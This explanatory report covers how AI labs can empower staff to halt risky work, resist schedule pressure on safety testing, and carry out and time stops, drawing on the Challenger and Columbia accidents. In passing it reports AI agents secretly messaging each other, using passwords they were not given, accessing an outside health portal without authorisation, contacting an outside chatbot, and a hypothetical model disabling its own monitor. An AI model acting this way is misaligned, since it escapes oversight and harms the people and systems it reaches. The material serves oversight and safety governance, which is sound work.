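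### What a lab can change

The simplest change is to write the duty to stop work into job descriptions. The on-call engineer's instructions could require him to pause any run whose model uses a password nobody gave it, and then tell the run's owner. He would then have to justify letting such a run continue, instead of having to justify pausing it.

A lab could copy California's rules for shutting down oil refineries. Perez explains that after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. This arrangement would suit products already in use. A recommendation can go unanswered, so the operator needs a deadline for replying.

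A duty to stop work can also become a way to blame staff. Havinga and colleagues note that companies often ask workers to sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, which gives the company someone to hold responsible after an accident. Eric Bertolet, a corporate safety manager, warned in Safety+Health that stop-work authority "can be an inappropriate shift of responsibility", because employers shouldn't be providing unsafe work in the first place. A lab should therefore keep the run's owner responsible for the run's safety and not punish a researcher for missing one odd log among thousands.

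Managers should thank people who raise false alarms, preferably in public. If the company had thanked the last person who stopped a run over a false alarm, and explained on Monday why the halt had been reasonable on the evidence, the engineer on call would have remembered that instead of the lost computing time. Because the outcome is often unclear, managers should judge an alarm by whether there was a good reason to raise it. They shouldn't charge the lost computing time to the team that reported the problem.

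A fast reply matters because so many workers in the RAD Group's survey thought speaking up was useless. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests borrowing from CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the President and other top officials. Any official could write a message, and the system delivered it to all its recipients at once, ahead of less urgent traffic. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

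With a system like CRITIC, the OpenAI team that first saw agents leaving each other messages could have alerted security staff and senior leaders at the same time, so no single manager could have withheld the report. The team would still have had to think the messages were worth reporting. Teams are more likely to think so if the threshold for reporting an ability is well below the threshold for a pause, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends.

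The person who called for a stop should be told what happened next. Safety experts quoted by Safety+Health advise employers to keep the worker informed during the investigation and to explain its conclusions. They also say an employer can't just replace the worker with someone willing to carry on. At a lab, the equivalent would be asking a second engineer to restart the run after the first refused.

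A lab can use drills to test whether these measures work. Many companies send their own staff fake phishing emails to see who reports them. A lab could likewise plant a suspicious transcript in a run's logs and measure how long someone takes to call for a halt. If nobody calls within a week, the lab has a problem that it would not have found by reading its policies. Drills also make staff suspect that real warnings might be drills, so the lab would need a rule that staff treat every case as real.

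### A formal route for dissent

Some disagreements last longer than an hour's halt. An employee may still believe that a release is unsafe after her manager, the safety team and the chief executive have considered the evidence and decided to go ahead. She may be wrong, but the lab needs a way to hear her that doesn't depend on the people who overruled her.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a Differing Professional Opinions process for employees who disagree with an established agency position. The employee submits the objection in writing, and a small panel that did not work on the original decision reviews it. The employee can propose candidates for one of the panel's seats. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides and has to explain the decision. The employee can then appeal to a higher official.

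A process like this produces a written objection and a written answer, which makes it harder for managers to say later that nobody warned them. But it often takes months, and managers still make the final decision. Filing an objection doesn't by itself stop the disputed work. For steps it can't take back, such as releasing a model for anyone to download, a lab could add a short automatic pause while a panel takes a first look at the objection.

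Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel that must resolve concerns as well as record them. A surrogate would argue the case so that the dissenter could stay anonymous. Anonymity would be difficult in a team of eight, where everyone knows who is worried about what. It would be easier for the Friday-night researcher, since dozens of people may have had access to the same logs.

Channels for dissent are no use if managers have already made up their minds. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart, engineers argued against launching it, and their managers heard them out and overruled them.

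### What AI staff have faced

In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign *non-disparagement agreements*, which barred them from ever criticising the company and from saying that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the story appeared, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the terms and released former staff from them.

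These agreements applied to people who were leaving, but they also affected those who stayed. Threatening to resign publicly is one of the few forms of leverage an employee has if the company ignores her objection to a run. Under the old terms, carrying out that threat could have cost her a large part of her savings. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, did criticise the company when he resigned that May, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

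In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism over risks, to set up anonymous ways of reaching the board, regulators and independent experts, to accept open criticism from staff, and to protect people who went public after other routes had failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which suggests they did not feel safe signing publicly.

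### Legal protection and the labs' own channels

US whistleblower laws have often covered only reports of illegal conduct, a gap that matters particularly for AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that a company could release an AI model without following its own safety policy and break no existing law. An employee who reported this might have had no protection. The report adds that existing protections are generally weaker in the private sector, which builds most of these models.

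California's SB-53, which took effect in January 2026, partly closes the gap. Developers of frontier models may not retaliate against covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act itself. The act requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an employee who reports that a developer broke a promise in its framework may be reporting a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and tell their directors about the reports at least every quarter.

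The act may not protect the Friday-night researcher. It covers employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and reading another team's logs may not have been part of her job. A catastrophic risk under the act means harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model using a stray password is far less serious, though it might breach the company's framework.

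It also protects reporting but not stopping work. Safety+Health describes a similar limit in ordinary US workplace law, which protects workers who refuse their own dangerous tasks more than those who stop someone else's. An employee who halts a colleague's run therefore depends mostly on the company's promises.

Those promises vary widely. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies and judged that Anthropic and G42 arguably had the strongest commitments on speaking up. xAI received 75% for promising to protect whistleblowers, including those who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on a broader measure, whether leaders had committed to a culture that takes risk seriously. xAI scored 50% on that measure but also removed thresholds that its own model had passed, so a good score here doesn't guarantee caution elsewhere.

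Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy let staff report suspected breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also ruled out non-disparagement terms that would discourage employees from raising safety concerns in public. That directly addresses the 2024 letter. However, an employee with a complaint about the officer's own decision would need to take it to someone else.

By July 2026, staff at AI companies were speaking far more openly. Perez reports that days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies signed a call for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

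Signing a letter alongside the chief executive takes less courage than telling him that his largest run should stop tonight. The letter shows that many employees are worried, but not whether they would act on a worry about a particular run. A lab could learn more by asking its own staff the RAD Group's questions in an anonymous survey: how often in the past six months they saw something they thought should be stopped, how often they said so, and what happened when they did.

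## Keeping safety checks from being bypassed under commercial pressure

A lab can have clear triggers, someone with stop authority and staff who speak up, and still release a model it has barely tested. Testing usually gets cut short without anyone deciding to drop it. The company has promised customers a date, training finishes late, and the testers get whatever time is left. Helen Toner said in her September 2026 interview, which WBOI carried, that every leading company will say it wants to build AI the right way, but each has "a competitor breathing down their neck".

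### Five ways to defeat a check

| What happens | Why it seems reasonable | A sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The test period shrinks | Training overran, and customers expect the model on Monday | Testers had fewer days than the plan gave them, or tested an earlier version than the one released |
| Managers reinterpret the threshold | The old wording never quite fitted this case | The definition changed after the result came in |
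| An exception becomes routine | Nothing went wrong last time | The same requirement has several exceptions in a row, with no end date |
| The burden of proof moves to whoever objects | Nobody has firm evidence of danger | Managers ask objectors for proof of harm, and treat an unfinished test as a pass |
| The safety team runs short of staff or computing power | Every team is short | Planned tests never ran, and managers refused requests for computing power |

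Any of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Testers may need fewer days because they have better tools, and a threshold may really have been badly worded. One way to tell is to look at a year of changes together. Changes made for good reasons should sometimes make a launch harder, so if every change made it easier, the changes were probably made to meet the launch date.

Most of these signs are visible only from inside the company. Investigators rarely see them in detail unless something has gone badly wrong, which is why the two space shuttle accidents are useful.

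### The night before Challenger

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected temperatures well below freezing for the next morning's shuttle launch in Florida. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, worried about the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints between the rockets' sections. Cold rubber is stiffer and takes longer to close a gap. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared using a cold seal to shoving a brick rather than a sponge into a crack.

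The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the evening from testimony. At about 8:45 pm, Thiokol's engineers in Utah began a conference call with NASA managers in Florida and Alabama. The engineers recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F, the temperature on the coldest earlier flight. On that flight, a year before, hot gas had blown past the first of two seals and left black soot behind it. Someone objected that a launch at 75°F had also left soot. Participants asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, but he couldn't, although he had been trying to get the data since October.

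George Hardy of NASA said he was "appalled" at Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, later said he objected because Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and under that rule the shuttle might not fly until April.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw they weren't persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, then asked Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided without polling the engineers. At about 11 pm they told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and that Thiokol recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight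 the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

Lund later told the commission that at ordinary reviews, Thiokol had to show that its rockets were ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved this. Five of the six joints of this kind held the next morning, so even an engineer who had proved that they would all fail would have been wrong. Reversing the usual rule meant that inconclusive evidence, which should have delayed the launch, allowed it instead.

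In July 1985, after hot gas had eroded a backup seal on an earlier flight, NASA had also placed a formal constraint on further launches. Mulloy waived it six times in a row. The senior managers responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint, the waivers or the argument with Thiokol's engineers. The launch director told the commission that he would not have launched if he had known. The commission found that NASA had no system that required managers at every level to consider each waiver.

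### How a fault becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), explains why a manager could sign six waivers without alarm. She called the process *normalisation of deviance*. People in an organisation gradually come to treat a departure from their own standards as normal, because they keep going ahead and nothing terrible happens. Over several years, engineers repeatedly found O-ring damage that the design did not allow for, acknowledged that it added to the risk, studied it, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the flight helped to justify accepting the next damage.

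Vaughan argued that the managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures and believed the seals were safe enough. The commission put more weight on pressure, and concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer. Both explanations can be true, but they call for different remedies. Penalties may deter a manager who knowingly takes a risk to meet a deadline, but they do little when the manager believes the fault is harmless. That manager needs to hear from someone who hasn't got used to the fault.

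Mulloy also argued that the shuttle had flown 24 times under the existing launch rules. That record was weak evidence of safety. Even if every flight had carried a 1-in-25 chance of disaster, a risk nobody would knowingly have accepted, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been (24/25)²⁴, or about 38%. A lab's record of uneventful releases is even weaker evidence, because each new model can do things that earlier ones could not.

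### Columbia and the space station schedule

NASA's design rules did not allow the shuttle's fuel tank to shed debris that could hit the shuttle, but the tank's foam insulation came off anyway. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found photographs of foam loss from 65 of the 79 missions with available images. As shuttles kept landing safely, NASA's staff came to see the damage as something to repair between flights. The Board described this as another case of normalisation, seventeen years after the O-ring failure on Challenger.

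In October 2002, a piece of foam about a foot long came off during a space shuttle launch and damaged one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing it as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required someone to solve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. The shuttle's managers chose a weaker label, an "action", and asked the tank's project office to report on the cause by 5 December, although the next launch was planned for 10 November. They later moved the deadline past the following flight, Columbia's, as well. Foam struck Columbia's wing during its launch in January 2003, and the shuttle broke up on its way home, killing its crew of seven.

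The managers were working towards the launch of Node 2, a section of the International Space Station. If the November flight had slipped past early December, NASA would have missed its date for Node 2, and the crew on the station would have exceeded a 180-day limit in orbit. The board concluded that the need to keep this schedule, along with years of getting used to foam, appeared to have influenced the decision to keep flying. It did not find that anyone had said or thought that the schedule mattered more than the crew.

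NASA's safety office could have challenged the decision, but instead it told the review before the November flight that there was a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same place again. Its calculation left out three earlier losses. The board later put the true rate of loss at about one flight in ten, ten times the safety office's estimate. In *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), the board writes that it expected safety staff to be deeply involved at every level of shuttle management but found them silent.

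### A technical authority outside the programme

The shuttle programme set its own technical requirements and decided when to waive them, while also having to meet the launch dates. The board wanted to separate these jobs. Its summary, reproduced in a later NASA review, called for a technical authority with "complete control over specifications and requirements, and waivers to them". The journalist Graham Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Steven Wallace, another member, said at a press conference that the authority could stay inside NASA as long as it was separate from the people responsible for the schedule (transcript on SpaceRef).

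Harold Gehman, who chaired the board, wanted a process for raising problems that would last after the shock of the accident had faded. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* quotes him as saying that NASA could not rely on senior managers to step in "when cost and schedule pressures have resumed".

NASA adopted the proposal but later changed it. At first, it gave the authority to named experts called warrant holders, who did not report to programme managers and were funded from headquarters. On questions of human safety, a warrant holder had the same standing as a programme manager, and headquarters settled disputes. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) called fully implementing this system the biggest challenge facing Rex Geveden, NASA's chief engineer. That summer, seven members of the group checking NASA's repairs warned in a separate comment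 that judging each repair on its own might make the overall effort look more successful than it was (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005, in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*).

After about a year, a new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved the authority into NASA's existing engineering departments and dropped the word "independent" from its name, but the main separation remained. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, the people who hold the authority are still funded from outside the projects they check, and a dispute can go as high as the administrator. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* limits when engineers may help waive requirements set at their own level, on the principle that nobody should check their own work. The arrangement came up for review in 2018, and NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records a decision to keep both the structure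 and the independent funding.

It is hard to say how much this improved safety. The shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011, without losing another crew. But NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of completing 22 flights safely was about two in three even if nothing had changed. NASA also reworked the foam and began inspecting the shuttle in orbit, so any improvement can't be credited to the technical authority alone. The history does show that an independent check can last for fifteen years in an organisation with strong schedule pressure, though NASA had an unusually good reason to keep it after losing two crews.

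### Short tests and missing computers, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had taken a backseat to "shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

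Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share of the company's computing power would have shrunk each year, because the promised 20% was based on what OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's total had then doubled every year, the team's share would have fallen to 5% by July 2025.

The time for testing also seems to have shrunk. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) notes that OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed safety tests for a later model, GPT-4o, into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI had invited staff to the launch party before testing began. A spokesperson replied that the company had not cut corners, but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

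The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had only days to test OpenAI's newest models. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities two months into testing. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it was confident in its methods.

Both newspapers relied heavily on unnamed sources, and OpenAI's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Software can run overnight what used to take a team several weeks, but it helps less with the slow part of testing, in which experts try one approach after another until something works. The reports suggest, but don't establish, that OpenAI used the time it saved to launch earlier rather than to run more tests.

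In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety document that usually accompanies a new model. It said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. It published the document about three weeks later. The company may well have done the tests, but anyone relying on the model before then had to take Google's word for it. A company can postpone almost any requirement that applies only to "full" releases if it also decides which releases count as full.

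### Whether things had improved by 2026

OpenAI has shown some signs of improvement on testing time. Its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra showed that test results could move a release date, which was in some doubt in 2024. But the companies' accounts of their 2026 pauses omit the number of days testers had with the final version of each model, which is the most useful figure.

The evidence on staffing is mixed. Anthropic had a backlog of unchecked training environments that spring because it had too few people checking them, and most of the extra engineers it moved to security work were there for a few months. OpenAI reportedly broke up its Preparedness team, which may have left more or fewer people working on catastrophic risks. Neither company has said what share of its computing power goes to safety work.

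Independence has changed least, because the staff with a formal say over safety at both companies are senior insiders. Toner pointed out that there is no settled science for developing AI safely, so every company is improvising and weighing the evidence a little differently. It therefore matters a great deal who weighs it. Most of the 2026 disclosures come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they can't show whether Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI did any better.

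### Gates, reporting lines, budgets and logs

A *gate* is a point in development that work may not pass until someone has approved a required check. A lab can add a minimum test time to the gate, such as 15 days with the finished model, which restarts if developers then change the model in a way that could affect the results. This prevents managers from making up for late training by shortening the tests. However, careless testing would still satisfy the rule as long as it lasted 15 days, and teams may come to treat the minimum as the normal amount. Developers can also hand over an unfinished version to start the 15 days early, then describe all later changes as minor.

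NASA's experience supports having safety staff report to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date. A head of testing will find it harder to tell a product manager that a launch must wait if that manager sets her pay. At a lab, the chief executive is ultimately responsible for every launch date, so a fully separate reporting line has to reach the board. However, safety staff who work apart from the developers hear about problems later and may understand the model less well.

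A protected budget would give the safety team a share of the lab's current computing power, rather than of what it had at some past date. It should also give safety tests priority in the weeks before a launch, when every team wants the same chips. The lab has to publish what the team actually received, or the promise could go unmet, as Superalignment's 20% did. Even then, a budget can't fix a shortage of experts, and a lab could still count ordinary product work as safety work to reach its target.

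A lab will sometimes have good reasons to skip a requirement. It can log each exception, recording the requirement, the reason, who approved it and its end date. A second exception to the same requirement could go automatically to the board. Under that rule, Mulloy's waivers would have reached the top of NASA by the second flight. Publishing the log would let outsiders count the exceptions, although the lab would have to leave out details that help attackers. People can still avoid the log by calling an exception something else. In 2002, NASA's managers called the foam loss an "action", so they did not have to record it as an anomaly.

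### Internal audit and the three lines of defence

Someone also has to check that the gates and logs work. Jonas Schuett, a legal scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests borrowing a model that became popular with banks after the 2008 financial crisis (*Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, 2022). The model divides responsibility for risk among three groups.

The first line is the people who build and sell the product. At a lab, the research leads and product managers would be responsible for the risks their own models create. The second line is specialists in areas such as safety, security and law, who advise the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line is *internal audit*, a company team that reports to the board and takes no part in building or testing models. It checks whether the other two lines are doing their work properly. For example, if the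 safety team tells the board that a model passed its tests, the auditors assess how far the board can trust those tests and report back to it.

Schuett gives several examples of what auditors could do at a lab. They could look for dangerous abilities that nobody had thought to test for, and sit in when developers discuss worrying results, since developers have reasons to play those down. They could also check whether staff were following the company's safety framework or only ticking boxes, and hear complaints from employees who did not trust their managers.

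There is little evidence that the three lines model prevents harm. In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal auditors, 75% said that their organisation used the model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The research he found covers only internal audit. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. Because this result concerns perceived risk, it might only mean that audits reassure managers.

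Critics in banking complain that the second line is often too close to the people making the money and not expert enough to challenge them. They also worry that each line relies on the others, so that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". At NASA, the foam passed through several layers of review before Columbia flew.

Internal audit also has weaknesses. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent, and few people understand both auditing and frontier models. Schuett admits that audits also cause delay. He thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws even in OpenAI's six months of work on GPT-4, and that correcting them might have taken further weeks or months. But he argues that a rushed release can be expensive too. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made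 mistakes in a public demonstration.

When Schuett revised that article in 2024, none of the frontier developers seemed to have an internal audit function, though he could only go by public information. According to his earlier article, Alphabet and Microsoft did have one. For a lab like Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, it matters whether the parent's auditors review tests of dangerous abilities or mainly the accounts.

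### A launch with testing ten days late

Suppose a lab has announced that it will launch a model on 25 June. It plans to give testers the finished model on 1 June, with 20 days for testing and four for review. Automated tests will take up the first ten days of testing, and experts will spend the other ten trying to make the model misbehave. Training then overruns, and the testers don't get the model until 11 June.

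If the launch date holds, testing still ends on 20 June, and the experts never start. They would have discovered on their fourth day that the model can switch off its own monitor. At the review, the product manager asks whether the tests have found anything serious, when he should ask whether they have finished. The answer to his question is no, and a reviewer who suspects that the experts would have found something has, like Boisjoly, no data to show him.

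| Countermeasure | What changes | When the lab finds the fault | How managers could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Testers get ten days instead of 20 | After the launch, if at all | They don't need to |
| A gate with a 15-day minimum | Testing runs to 25 June, and the launch moves to 30 June | 24 June | Start the clock with an unfinished version |
| A separate reporting line | The head of testing refuses to sign, and takes the dispute to the chief executive or the board | 24 June, if they let testing continue | Persuade the chief executive that the automated tests are enough |
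| A protected budget | Twice the computing power halves the automated tests, and the experts start on 16 June | 19 June | Lend the chips to another team in early June |
| A logged exception | The launch goes ahead over an executive's signature, and the experts start that day | 28 June, three days after the launch | Call the shorter tests a new process, so that there is no exception to log |
| Internal audit | Auditors later tell the board that testing has shrunk at three launches in a row | Probably too late for this launch | Restrict what the auditors may see |

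The gate and the budget work best here, mainly because neither depends on anyone winning an argument on 20 June. The logged exception is much better than nothing if the model runs on the lab's own servers, because the lab can withdraw the model on 28 June, but it is little use if people have already downloaded it.

This result depends on how soon the fault appears. The gate and the budget each give the experts only five days, so if they had needed eight days to find the fault, they would have missed it under either measure alone. With both measures, the experts have all ten days they were meant to have. They would find the fault on 23 June, and if it were easy to fix, the lab could launch on 30 June. The head of testing would have to ask the chief executive for a delay of five days instead of ten, which is much easier to request.

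## Carrying out a stop and deciding when to resume

A lab can postpone a launch without switching anything off. Work that is already running is harder to stop, because someone has to find it, end it, check that it has ended and later decide whether it may start again.

Suppose the company in the Friday-night example has adopted Hastings-Woodhouse's scheme. The researcher calls at ten, and the senior colleague on duty has to halt the run without asking anyone. He has the authority and the computer permissions, but so far he knows only that a model somewhere in the company has used a password nobody gave it.

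### From the phone call to the restart

He first needs a list of what is running and who owns it. The logs point to one RL run, but another team may also be testing the same model, and forty engineers are using a recent checkpoint to write code. Without a list, he will stop the run whose logs the researcher happened to be reading and may miss the rest. OpenAI now keeps a register for its research systems. According to CIOL, every job must register with Control Room, the company's central stopping system, before it can get output from a model.

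Next he chooses how much to halt. Perez distinguishes hard stops, which revoke an AI system's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which cut its permissions or its access to tools. A soft stop on Friday might block the run's access to other machines while letting training continue. That would interrupt less work, but he would need to know which access matters, and he doesn't know that at five past ten. When nobody knows the cause, halting too much and then resuming work piece by piece is safer, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

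Giving the stop command is usually the quickest step. But a job listed as stopped may have left something running, such as a program the model started on another machine. CIOL notes that when Control Room ends a job, the underlying research process may continue, although it gets no further output from the model. So the person stopping the run also checks the machines it was using, cancels any password the model found, and watches long enough to see that nothing new happens.

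The person carrying out the stop should save the evidence before anyone cleans up. Security staff will want to wipe an affected machine, while investigators will want it left alone. Copying the logs and the latest checkpoint first lets both do their jobs. OpenAI's repairs in early July cleared the agents' messages before its leaders knew about them.

The run's owner and the engineers using the checkpoint need to hear about the halt that night. Other organisations may need to hear too if the model reached their systems. They can't change their passwords until they know about the incident, though the company may want to understand it before announcing it. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* describes how an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on 18 June 2026 while looking up public spending on medicines.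 OpenAI found the incident 54 days later, on 11 August, and took another 30 days to tell the Australian government. Officials said the agent had not reached anyone's personal data. OpenAI has since notified dozens of other organisations about agents that got round security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems.

The team's last job on the day it stops a run is to write down what has to happen before the run restarts. If the team waits a few days, it will know how much time and money the halt has taken, and will probably set conditions that are easier to meet.

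### Why some stops need a sequence

Some machines are dangerous to stop suddenly. For example, a robot arm that needs power to hold a heavy part would drop it if the power were cut at once. IEC 60204-1, a machinery standard that Perez cites, distinguishes three categories of stop. In the first, the operator cuts the power immediately. In the second, the machine comes to rest under power, which is then cut. In the third, the machine comes to rest under power, and the power stays on.

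Chemical plants have a more serious version of this problem. Cutting all the power to a hot reactor also cuts its cooling, while the chemicals inside go on reacting. Operators shut off the supply of ingredients first and keep the cooling on until the reaction has died down. US workplace-safety rules require these plants to write down when an emergency shutdown is necessary and to assign the shutdown to qualified operators. They also require a written procedure for restarting afterwards, which most rules on AI do not.

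When a train stops, controllers have to hold the trains behind it and reroute the rest, so Perez describes a railway stop as both sequenced in time and coordinated across the network. A stop can also remove a safeguard by accident. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked locomotive and shut down its engine, which had been keeping up the pressure in the train's air brakes. The crew had not set enough handbrakes, and the train, which was carrying crude oil, rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic and derailed, killing 47 people.

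A lab could make a similar mistake by cutting off a whole cluster of computers, including the systems that record what the model was doing. It is better to stop the model first and the recording last. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", but Perez points out that it doesn't define that state. A lab can decide beforehand what a safe state is for each kind of work.

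| Work | Danger of a sudden halt | A safer way to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | Little; the lab loses the work since the last checkpoint | Kill the job |
| RL run with tools | Programs that the model started may carry on | Cut its access to tools, stop the model, then check each machine |
| Many agents on one task | Some carry on after the others stop | Stop the whole batch at once |
| Agent moving a customer's records | Half the records are in each database | Finish or undo the current step, then stop |
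| Model that a hospital relies on | Staff lose a tool in the middle of their work | Switch to an older model, with notice if possible |

Stopping work in a careful sequence takes time, which the lab may not have during an attack. If an agent is copying passwords out of the company, leaving a customer database half-moved is probably less harmful than letting the agent continue. The instructions for each kind of work should therefore cover both a careful stop and a fast one, including when to use the fast one, so that the person on duty doesn't have to work this out alone at night.

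### How an order about foreign nationals stopped everyone

The scope of a stop also depends on how precisely the company can tell its users apart. According to Perez, Anthropic released a new model in two versions in June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Claude Fable 5, released to the public on 9 June, was the same model with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic.

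Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Those who lost access included Americans, whom the order did not target, and the cyber-defenders the programme was meant to help.

A lab can list in advance which countries, customers and features it can switch off separately, and how long each takes. It could then tell officials, before they sign an order, what the order would actually stop. This preparation doesn't require collecting passports in case a government asks, which would be unreasonable to expect of every AI company.

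The models returned in stages. The New York Times reported on 26 June that the government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos. Anthropic restored access on 30 June and redeployed Fable 5 worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. A staged return lets a lab look for problems while few people are using the model. The condition for this return was narrow, however, because blocking one bypass with a filter doesn't show that there are no others.

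### The time to notice, decide and halt

To stop a model, someone has to notice the problem, someone has to decide to act, and then the system has to halt. Each step takes time, and a company that claims it can stop a model in seconds is usually describing only the last one.

OpenAI has published time limits for parts of this process. Its monitoring should produce an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, as Fortune reported in August 2026. The pause rule for the most serious alerts then gives staff another 30 minutes. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November, says the new system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If every limit were met, the longest delay from detection to halt would be about an hour, with the halt itself taking roughly 1% of that time.

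Stopping the run took longer in the incident of 20 September, in which a model in training contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after about 12 minutes according to CIOL, or about 15 according to Mediafax. A person responded three minutes later, but the run continued until about two and a half hours after the alert because staff were confused about whether the monitoring system should have stopped it automatically.

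| Delay | OpenAI's published limit | 20 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From the model's action to an alert | None; the 30-minute target starts only when monitoring picks something up | 12 to 15 minutes |
| From the alert to a decision | 30 minutes, for the most serious alerts | Most of the two and a half hours |
| From the decision to a halt | 35 seconds, since Control Room | Not published separately |

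Assuming the alert counted as one of the most serious, if staff had followed the 30-minute rule and Control Room had been in use, the run would have stopped after about 43 minutes instead of two hours and 42 minutes, based on CIOL's figures. Nearly all of the time saved comes from the rule. Control Room would have helped mainly if it had also removed the confusion about who, or what, was supposed to act. Its most useful feature may therefore be that a monitoring system can now order a stop through it.

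The system also stops model output if Control Room itself goes down, so a technical fault can't leave the lab with models running and no way to halt them, though an outage then interrupts research. The system covers only research, because OpenAI has separate ways to take down the models that customers use. CIOL points out that OpenAI has published no independent tests of the system's speed.

OpenAI has published how long it took to notice a few incidents, ranging from 12 minutes in September to 54 days in the Australian case. Nobody can calculate a typical time from the known incidents, because the ones that take longest to notice haven't been found yet. After the September alert, OpenAI looked back and found other times when agents had reached outside services, and its monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some of them.

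### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez's finding that nothing stopped the system in about 80% of AI incidents is based on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. He started with about 1,400 cases and kept 1,213. Two language models from rival companies classified the cases independently, under a protocol he had fixed in advance. They recorded whether anything stopped the system, who stopped it, and, if nobody did, whether anyone could have.

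The fixed protocol is a strength because it kept Perez from adjusting the categories after he saw the results. Using two companies' models also helps, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't establish that a label is right.

The 80% figure is also easy to misread. In many cases there may have been nothing left to stop, since a faked video has done much of its damage once people have watched it. The database also probably makes stops look rarer than they are, because journalists rarely hear about it when an engineer stops a system before it hurts anyone. And much of the database covers products in use, such as biased risk scores and driverless cars, rather than training runs inside a lab.

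Stops became more common as systems became more autonomous. Perez treats this as an early sign of the trouble agents will cause, but stops may have increased partly because harm from autonomous systems is easier to see. People notice immediately when a self-driving car hits something, whereas a biased score can go unnoticed for years.

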